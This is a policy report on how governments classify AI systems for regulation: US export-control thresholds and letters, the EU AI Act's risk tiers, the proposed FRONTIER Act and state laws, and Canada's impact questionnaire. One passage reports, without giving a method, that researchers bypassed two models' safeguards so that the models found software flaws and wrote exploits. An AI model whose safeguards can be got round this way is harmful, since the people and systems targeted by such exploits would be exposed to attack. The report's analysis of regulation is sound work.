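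Both bounds require judgement. The Stanford study examined how US government agencies used powerful computers and how critical the machines were to their work, but a foreign government might accept a cruder answer or let a slower machine run for weeks. Buyers who can link ordinary computers into clusters push the lower bound above the best single computer in the shops. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* includes clusters of easily available workstations or personal computers in its definition of high-performance computers. The US limits also had to rise repeatedly as ordinary machines improved.

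For AI models, the lower bound is roughly the ability of the best open-weight model. The upper bound is harder to find, since officials would have to know how capable a model must be before it gives real help with, say, a cyberattack on a power grid. Because open-weight models trail the best closed ones closely, a control on a closed model's weights may be justified for only a year or less.

### A limit that allows for redesign

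When a control depends on a single number, designers have an incentive to stay just below it. The Missile Technology Control Regime, another voluntary group of exporting countries, faced this problem with rockets. Its strictest category covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A manufacturer could build a rocket that carries 400 kilograms for 400 kilometres and argue that its payload is too small for the category.

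The regime requires governments to consider the trade-off between range and payload, because a rocket can generally fly farther with a lighter load or carry more over a shorter distance. If the rocket in the example could carry 500 kilograms for 320 kilometres, it belongs in the strict category whatever standard load its brochure lists. Governments also judge range by the rocket's maximum capability and ignore restrictions that its operator could remove.

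BIS applied a similar idea to quantum computers, which may one day break common codes. Their usefulness depends on the number of qubits, the basic units of quantum information, and on how often operations go wrong. Entry 4A906 covers machines with at least 34 qubits if their error rate is at most one in 10,000. From 100 qubits, the limit is one in 1,000. The limit keeps rising with the number of qubits, so a designer can't avoid the controls simply by giving up some accuracy to gain size. Machines with 2,000 or more qubits are covered whatever their error rate.

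AI systems have comparable trade-offs, since longer computation or better tools can make up for a smaller model. Testing a product only in its default settings would be like judging a rocket only with its advertised payload. A rule closer to the missile regime's would consider the best performance a user could reach by changing those settings.

### The first attempt to list AI, 2018 to 2020

The Commerce Control List already had an entry, 4A004, for "neural computers", which CSET describes as AI systems that learn from examples. But the entry's technical note limits it to devices whose hardware can adjust the strength and number of connections between many components, so it does not cover an AI model running on ordinary chips.

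In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress told the government to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, explains that officials must weigh three factors before adding a technology to the list: its development in other countries, the effect of a control on its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread abroad. The first and third factors resemble the lower bound for computers, since a control achieves little if other countries already have the technology.

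In November 2018, BIS asked the public which technologies to control. One of the 14 broad fields it listed was AI and machine learning, with subfields such as computer vision and speech recognition. Controlling whole fields would have covered phone assistants and photo apps, so BIS asked how to identify the parts that mattered for security.

The first AI control that followed, in January 2020, was very narrow. It covered software specially designed to train a neural network to analyse satellite and aerial images and three-dimensional maps. The software also had to meet four conditions: it had to have a graphical interface in which users mark examples of an object, adjust those examples for differences in scale, colour and rotation, train the network on them, and find the object in new images by matching its rotation pattern. Exports to every country except Canada needed a licence.

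Each condition kept harmless software out of the entry but also gave developers a way around it. For example, a program that did the same job without a graphical interface would not be covered. The control also did not cover general-purpose models, which were much weaker then. Cremean finds that the government has been slow to list AI and that its software controls cover only niche systems. She thinks officials held back because many such controls would not work.

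BIS put the imagery software in a temporary holding category, 0Y521, where the Y is replaced by the letter for the type of product (D for software). The category lets BIS control an item quickly while it decides on a permanent entry or seeks agreement from other countries. A listing lasts one year unless BIS extends it.

### The 2025 entry for model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried a much broader approach in January 2025. Its "AI Diffusion Rule" tightened controls on advanced chips and created entry 4E091 for the weights of the most capable closed models, with a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. BIS said the rule was meant to regulate how the most advanced models and large clusters of chips spread around the world.

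The notes took up far more space than the entry itself. Developers had to count the operations used in later training as well as the first stage. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations that produced the data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. Without these rules, a company could train one very large model and use its answers to train a smaller one that stayed below the cut-off.

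Published weights were exempt, and so were models built from them, unless the additional training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the training operations. Another exclusion exempted closed models trained with less computation than the best published methods would require to match the strongest open-weight model. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* points out that this could exempt a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

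This exclusion built the lower bound of the 1990s method into the entry, so the effective cut-off would rise as open-weight models improved, without a new rule. The entry had no equivalent for the upper bound, because it did not tie 10^26 operations to a particular military use. The entry would also have left out both general-purpose models in the table of example systems. The frontier model falls just short of the cut-off, and the small model would be excluded despite its high cyber scores because its weights are public.

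The entry required a licence to export a qualifying model's weights to any destination. The law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, lists 18 allies and partners for which BIS would usually approve applications. BIS would usually refuse applications for other destinations. An exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export weights without a licence to any country not under an arms embargo.

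BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and had told staff not to enforce it. But the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, and entry 4E091 was still on the control list in August 2026. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

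The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the decision not to enforce a licence requirement was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress before it took effect. The department had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion. For 18 months, exporters reading the regulations would have found a requirement that officials had promised not to enforce.

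### The letter about two named models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed the next control through an is-informed letter to the AI company Anthropic, without a published entry. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), press reports traced the letter to a company's warning that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards. The bypass reportedly let users get the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

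Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. On June 26 the department exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The department withdrew the licence requirement on June 30, after about two and a half weeks of negotiations, although S&P Global (2026) described the reversal as partial.

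The letter relied on a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies, and on a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for that worry, but it found no precedent for using these provisions to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

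The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using cloud software was not an export if the customer received no underlying code or technology. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

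### China's draft

On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of export bans and restrictions. The draft would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The AI items range from advanced large models to agents, according to Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026).

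The proposed bans cover the core technology of large models trained on important and sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work. These criteria seem designed to protect state secrets and China's technical lead more than to rank models by danger. A weak model trained on sensitive records could face a ban that might not apply to a much more capable model trained on public text.

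The draft would restrict deploying some models overseas but not providing access to them through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). That is close to the older US view of cloud software and the reverse of the Anthropic letter. A Chinese company could let foreigners use a restricted model on servers in China but would need permission to install it abroad. This would protect the model from copying but would not stop a foreign user from asking it for help with an attack. AsiaOne presents the draft as part of China's rivalry with the United States, while Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry calls it routine and not aimed at any country.

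### Naming a model or defining a class

Officials may prefer to name a model because it is faster, as the Anthropic letter shows. They acted soon after the model's release, without first finding a number that separated it from every other model. The 2018 request for comments took more than a year to produce one narrow entry, and the 2025 entry never took practical effect. If a model lets strangers break into important systems, waiting for a well-drafted class would be a mistake.

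The letter named exactly two models, but it affected every user, including Americans whom the department had no wish to block. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government published neither the letter nor its reasons, so competitors could not tell whether their own models would bring the same response. Anthropic maintained that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. If that was right, similar models received different treatment. Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, with which it already had a dispute. A published test would have made that suspicion easier to check.

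Just Security explains that the department has fairly often used is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and that broader public rules often follow. The Anthropic letter instead covered all foreigners, so it worked more like a general rule, but the department issued it through the process for a single transaction.

That process has few checks. At a House hearing in July 2026, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler confirmed the letter had no interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications but do not have to approve such letters. Kessler said the government had made its own assessment of the risk. Representative Gregory Meeks objected that private letters were replacing transparent rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress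 should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement.

Congressional review may also be weaker for a letter to a single company. GAO notes that the law requiring agencies to submit rules to Congress exempts rules that address one identified entity and are based on its circumstances, and such a letter would probably qualify. But defining a class doesn't guarantee that judges will review the decision closely. *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk* cites a federal appeals court's view that decisions to list an item are in effect unreviewable. The main safeguards of a public listing are that everyone can read it and that the same words apply to every company.

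As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that worry it and publish them in 0Y521, the holding category it used for imagery software. Other developers would then know which thresholds concern the government, and the control would cover any model that met them, including a renamed version of Fable. BIS needs the Defense and State departments' agreement to use the category, which would provide some of the review that the letter lacked. Officials would also have to reconsider a description written in a hurry, because of the one-year limit.

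BIS would still need a good parameter. If it cannot say what makes a model dangerous, it has nothing to publish, and a numerical threshold chosen too quickly could miss the next dangerous model or catch many safe ones. A letter could still cover the first few weeks of an emergency, as long as it expired unless BIS published a general description to replace it.

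## Choosing what to classify: the model, the application or the company

The Diffusion Rule and the Anthropic letter both controlled models. Regulators can instead classify the applications built on a model, or the company that develops the model. This choice determines who has legal duties and which dangers a regulation can address.

A model-level tier applies before anyone has chosen a use for the model. That matters for dangers that arise during training, such as a tendency to deceive, because users can rarely detect or repair them. But a model's developer seldom knows whose job application or medical scan the model will process. An application-level tier handles this better because it is based on the use. A CV-screening tool and a spam filter may run on the same model, but mistakes in the first can keep people from getting jobs. However, an application-level tier has no effect until somebody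 puts the model to a covered use.

A company-level tier covers how a developer behaves, including how it vets staff, guards research secrets and uses models it never releases. But it can miss a small firm with a dangerous product.

### The EU's two tracks

The AI Act uses two of these units. It classifies AI systems, its term for applications, mainly by use, and general-purpose models by training compute as a proxy for ability. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

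The Act places most duties on the "provider", roughly the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.

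The maker of the CV-screening tool in the table of example systems would therefore be responsible for the tool, while another company would be responsible for the model inside it. A company that builds a product on its own model has both sets of duties.

Even two tracks leave gaps. The Commission's guidelines exclude models that only play chess or predict the weather from the model track, even if their training took 10^24 operations, because they perform a narrow set of tasks. The protein design model would probably be excluded for the same reason. Protein design is not a listed high-risk use either, so the model could be covered by neither track.

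The model track has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that lawmakers postponed the other track until December 2027 for listed uses and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The case for classifying companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to large developers as companies. Its sample wording places a developer in the tier if it spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. The paper does not propose this approach for narrow systems such as facial recognition.

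They mainly argue that some dangers don't belong to any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each could look acceptable alone, but the company could create a serious danger by connecting them.

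Company-level rules also spare regulators from defining what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune models (train them further for a particular purpose) and combine them with other software, and a model-level rule must specify which of these changes requires a new report. A company-level rule can instead require regular reports on any dangerous abilities the developer has found, with extra reports before major decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

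They also criticize application-level rules. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI affecting access to jobs, loans and other services. It defined decisions so broadly that a business might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media. But the problem may be the bill's drafting more than the choice to regulate applications. Mayer Brown notes that under the EU's draft guidance, a tool that ranks job applicants can be high-risk, while one that checks job adverts for discriminatory wording is not.

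One objection to company-level rules is that a developer could divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. Their reply works well for subsidiaries, but less well for independent companies that share a project.

They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models. They still think company-level rules would be necessary for the leading developers, but admit they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. The small open-weight model in the table is one such system. It has high cyber scores, but a spending trigger would miss it if its developer had a modest budget.

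The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants a federal standards body to define frontier models by the abilities that create the risks. That definition could cover a small model with those abilities. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous properties if finding one brings them under the law.

### The FRONTIER Act's company tiers

In July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which covers developers based on their models and sets how much they must do based on company size. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step. The bill creates three tiers, and companies in a higher tier also have the duties of those below.

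| Tier | Who is in it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model it releases; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report on catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months |
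| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate and report at least every six months |

The revenue and spending figures are totals for the previous 36 months and include the company's affiliates, which makes it harder to avoid a tier by splitting up the business. Spread evenly, $1 billion over 36 months is about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample figure. A company must exceed both amounts, so a laboratory that had spent $12 billion but earned $40 million would stay in the lowest tier. If it released nothing, it would have no model reports to publish, but it would still have to report critical incidents. A trigger based on spending alone would put it in the top tier.

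The auditor checks each year whether a company followed its own framework, while the verification organisation judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Its standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing, in certain ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

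An audit does little good if a company can weaken its framework whenever the framework becomes inconvenient. The advocacy group ARI complains that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years. To limit this, the bill would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks and would require large developers to publish their reasons for any significant change.

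According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict or suspend any frontier developer's model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, regardless of the developer's size.

But the bill depends heavily on its threshold for models. The frontier model in the table falls just below that threshold, so the company that developed it would have no duties unless the company had also trained a larger model. Even then, the safety framework would have to cover only models above the threshold. The bill would therefore not address a danger created by combining smaller models, which was one of the main reasons Ball and Ramakrishnan gave for regulating companies. The EU would presume that the same frontier model posed systemic risk.

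### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also starts with models trained using more than 10^26 operations. It reserves its heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, originally selected companies by their spending on training computation, but amendments replaced that test with California's revenue threshold. The two laws still impose different duties. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. New York also requires large developers to register with a state office.

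Some companies would be classified differently under the state laws and the federal bill. A frontier developer with annual revenue of $100 million and $2 billion of AI spending over three years would be large only under the federal bill, while one with annual revenue of $600 million and $500 million of AI spending over the same period would be large only under the state laws.

The federal bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Its sponsors aim this clause at SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, so the federal government would oversee frontier developers while states kept much of their power over applications.

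### A model fine-tuned by someone else

Whether regulators classify models, applications or companies, they must decide what happens when one changes. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model can still count as the same model while its own provider continues to develop it. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and track the total training compute. If it learns that the total will pass 10^25 operations, it has two weeks to notify the Commission.

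Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines suggest checking whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold is 10^24 operations for the small open-weight model, which was trained with 3 × 10^24, and about 2.7 × 10^25 for the frontier model, which was trained with 8 × 10^25.

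A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone modifying the frontier model without knowing its training compute would become a provider after using about an eighth as much compute as someone who knew it.

The new provider's documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

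The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, which is meant to spare ordinary businesses that adapt a model to their own needs. But removing a model's safeguards may take very little computation, so the threshold is a poor guide to added danger. The Commission could still rely on the broader test of a significant change, because the threshold is only indicative and the guidelines are not binding.

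The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning towards its 10^26 threshold but does not make clear whether a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model has "trained" one. If so, the firm would have to publish a report when it released its version, but would be exempt from the heavier duties under the size tests.

### A product that combines several models

When a product combines several general-purpose models, each supplier remains responsible for its own model, and the company that combines them is usually the provider of the product. A supplier outside Europe can unequivocally exclude the EU from the markets where its model is offered. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider of the model as well as the product.

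The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines for high-risk systems treat several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or output materially influences a decision about a person, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. A company therefore could not avoid the high-risk tier by having one program score job applicants and another rank the scores. The law firm Freshfields notes a narrow exception for separable parts that do only procedural or preparatory work.

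It is less clear who must act when the parts come from different vendors. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one system gives each patient a risk score before surgery. A second uses that score when advising on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to warn nurses that a patient is getting worse. The first vendor then updates its system, following a plan that its conformity assessment already covered. The scores become more accurate, but the other two systems were tested with the old scores and may now perform worse.

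No vendor has made a change that clearly requires a new assessment, yet the combination may be more dangerous. Treating the three systems as one would help regulators classify them, but they would still have to decide whether the hospital, which connected the systems, or one of the vendors should reassess the whole.

### An agent that gains new tools

The AI Act requires a high-risk system already on the market to undergo a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Whoever makes the change, vendor or customer, must have the system reassessed, and a customer who makes it becomes the provider. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for screening job applicants, then uses it to judge staff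 for promotion and adds software that analyses video recordings.

New tools that let an agent act more independently could count as a substantial modification, unless the vendor included them in the original assessment. Vendors therefore have a reason to make that assessment broad. The one-third test for models doesn't help here, because connecting an agent to a payment system requires no training.

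A general-purpose agent may have no original assessment to compare with. Suppose an employer gives an agent access to its personnel files and asks it to fill a vacancy, and the agent starts ranking candidates on its own initiative. This is a high-risk use, but nobody deliberately chose it. Schnurr finds the Act's rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to such cases.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would often place the duty on the agent's vendor from the start. If a vendor presents a product as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the product counts as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing encourages them. This would make it clear who holds the duty, but it could also put many ordinary office assistants in the high-risk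 tier.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that adds a significant new feature to a frontier model must publish a new report if the change calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer stays in the same tier. A customer that adds the same feature to a model it licenses would have no such duty unless it was also a frontier developer.

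## Sorting by function and setting of use

The EU's AI Act classifies applications by risk mainly through lists of uses. A company checks its system against the bans, then product safety law, then a list of high-risk uses, and finally a short list of exemptions. Canada's government instead scores its own systems with a questionnaire.

### Banned practices

The European Commission's *AI Act*, a web page that summarises the law, lists nine banned practices:

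- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
- live biometric identification by police in public places
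- generating sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

Several of these bans have exceptions. The first eight have applied since February 2025. Lawmakers added the ninth in 2026, and it took effect on December 2 of that year.

Some bans require an estimate of harm. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of AI that exploits a person's vulnerabilities, which the Act bans only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company may therefore have to predict how much harm its product will do before knowing whether the product can be sold.

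The CV-screening tool in the table of example systems does none of these nine things, so its maker next checks whether it is high-risk.

### AI in regulated products

Annex I of the Act lists EU safety laws for products such as machinery, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and if those laws require the product to undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body.

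Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives examples of safety components from the Commission's draft, including collision detection in machinery and software that monitors gas where there is a risk of explosion. Software that recommends music in a connected toy is not a safety component, even though toys are regulated products.

The 2026 amending law narrowed the definition. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the law's text, explains that the old wording was too unclear for companies to apply and risked putting too many systems in the high-risk tier. A system now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software that only helps the user, improves performance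 or adds convenience does not have a safety function.

The medical imaging component's classification depends on what it does. Software that analyses scans can be a medical device in its own right, so it may not matter whether it is also a safety component. If the component were part of a scanner and only made images load faster, the new definition would probably exclude it.

The requirement for an outside assessment can also be interpreted in different ways. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) finds that the Commission reads the requirement broadly, so it may cover more products than businesses had assumed. But the amending law clarifies that a manufacturer does not have to hire an outside assessor just because its product is classified as high-risk. The manufacturer can still show compliance by following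 official technical standards if the product's own safety law allows it.

### The listed uses

A system that is not part of a regulated product can still be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists the specific uses that qualify, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

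Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider must settle this before selling the system. Adding a human reviewer does not change the system's purpose, so the CV-screening tool is high-risk even if a manager reads every CV it ranks. The spam filter matches no listed use.

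Small differences in purpose can decide how a system is classified. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a listed use, but assessing a company's is not. The draft counts sole traders as people but excludes a system that scores an unincorporated small business using only business data. Business and personal finances may be hard to separate for someone who works alone.

A system's risk tier can also depend on whom it is used for. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering is acting for itself, so its system is not high-risk under the law-enforcement heading. If the police asked the firm to help with a case, the firm would be acting on their behalf, and its system could fall under that heading.

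### The exit for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk tier if it matches a listed use but plays only a minor part in the decision. To qualify, the system must meet one of four conditions, which the draft illustrates with examples. The exemption does not apply to AI in regulated products.

| Condition | Example that could qualify | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
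| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents into fixed folders | Labelling documents as more or less useful |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed assessment | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefit claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

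For example, a system that sorts school applications by the grade or level applied for is exempt from the high-risk tier, even though admission to education is a listed use, because it only groups applications by what each applicant wrote on the form. If it also ranked the applicants, it would stay in the high-risk tier.

In an example from the Commission, a system looks for unusual hiring decisions by comparing recruiters' decisions with past patterns. That could meet one of the four conditions for the exemption, but the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. This is profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption, even if those people are the recruiters and not the applicants.

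Under the profiling rule, most tools that judge individuals probably don't qualify for the exemption. This includes the CV-screening tool, because predicting how well someone will do a job is a form of profiling. In practice, the exemption mainly covers software that handles paperwork. A tool can use personal data and still qualify, since simply recording someone's age or height is not necessarily profiling.

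Sources differ on how broad the exemption should be. Gasiola and colleagues treat the four conditions as signs that a system poses no significant risk. The Commission treats them as the complete test, so a provider cannot qualify by showing in some other way that its system is harmless, and it wants the conditions read narrowly. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites the legal scholar Wachter's concern that industry lobbying made the exemptions too broad. The Commission's reading would answer part of that criticism if courts accept it.

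Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies to leave the tier. They must document their reasoning before they sell the system, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The amending law shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register, which gives regulators a list of systems to check.

### When the rules apply

EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council approved the amending law in late June 2026. The law delayed the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

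Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Companies that follow the standards are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act those standards cover. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

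The guidelines were also late. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that they were due on February 2, 2026, and that more than 110 European businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause. The Commission published its draft on May 19 and took comments until July 23. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gave the end of the year as the target for adoption. The guidelines appear to be still in draft, since *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), from November 24, reports no final version. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

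### Canada's points system

Since 2019, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system to make or support administrative decisions. The directive does not cover private companies.

The assessment is a multiple-choice questionnaire whose answers are worth different numbers of points. The risk questions cover the project, the algorithm, the data, the type of decision and its effects on people's rights, health and finances. They also cover how long those effects would last and whether they would be reversible. Their points add up to a raw score. Other questions give points for reducing the risk, for example by consulting outsiders, testing the data for bias or giving people a way to challenge decisions.

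If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of the highest possible raw score, determines the level.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Some of the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Brief and reversible | Few special measures; the system may decide alone |
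| II | 26–50% | Short-term and probably reversible | Outside review; the system may still decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | Lasting and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision; the head of the department approves the system |
| IV | 76–100% | Permanent | A person makes the final decision; the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, approves the system |

Suppose a Canadian department wants to use the CV-screening tool and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the questionnaire has 200 risk points and 100 mitigation points. The tool's raw score is 110, or 55%, which is Level III. The department earns 82 mitigation points, so it deducts 15% of the raw score, or 16.5 points. That leaves 93.5, or about 47%, which is Level II. With 79 mitigation points, the department would have deducted nothing, the tool would have stayed at Level III, and a person would have had to make every final decision.

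Three points for safeguards can decide whether the tool may reject applicants by itself. The method limits this effect by keeping the deduction small. A system can drop by only one level, and it can move from Level III to Level II only if its raw score is below about 59%. But departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, and one whose system scores near that boundary has a strong reason to look for a few more mitigation points.

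Canada's immigration department, for example, rated the system it uses to sort visitor visa applications as Level II. The system can find a straightforward applicant eligible but cannot refuse anyone, and officers decide the other cases. Under the EU's approach, a system that helps examine visa applications would be in a listed area from the start, and the provider would have to argue that the system's task was minor.

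The Canadian method lets several moderate concerns add up to a high tier, which the EU's lists don't do. But its points look more exact than they are, because they come from answers to a questionnaire, not from measurements of how often a system fails or how much harm it causes.

### How safe a high-risk system must be

Levy and Perl argue that no major AI framework quantifies acceptable risk, so a company can learn that its system is high-risk without learning how reliable the system must be. Aviation is stricter, allowing a critical function such as flight control to fail no more than once in a billion operating hours.

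One proposal is for regulators to set a maximum failure rate and the conditions in which it applies, and for testers to check each system statistically. A tester makes many small random changes to an input, such as an image, and records how confident the system becomes in its most likely wrong answer. The tester then uses these records to estimate how often a random change would cause an error. In trials on small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the estimates were within one percentage point of exact calculations.

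This could work well for an automatic braking system, but it covers only ordinary errors, not deliberate attacks, and its statistical assumptions do not always hold for language models. It would also help less with the CV-screening tool, because people disagree about which applicants it should have chosen, and a tool that is unfair in the same way every time can still pass a consistency test.

### How other governments sort uses

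The US federal government has a single upper tier for its own systems, called "high-impact" AI. In April 2025, the White House budget office defined this in memorandum M-25-21 as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and give people a way to appeal.

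As in the EU, human oversight does not take a system out of the tier. But the words "principal basis" are open to interpretation, so an agency that treats an AI ranking as one of several factors may conclude that the ranking is not high-impact, even if its staff usually follow it. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive particular requirements if following them would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. Agencies must report waivers to the budget office and publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. One advantage of a waiver over a lower classification is that the system stays in the high-impact tier and the agency has to give a reason for the exception.

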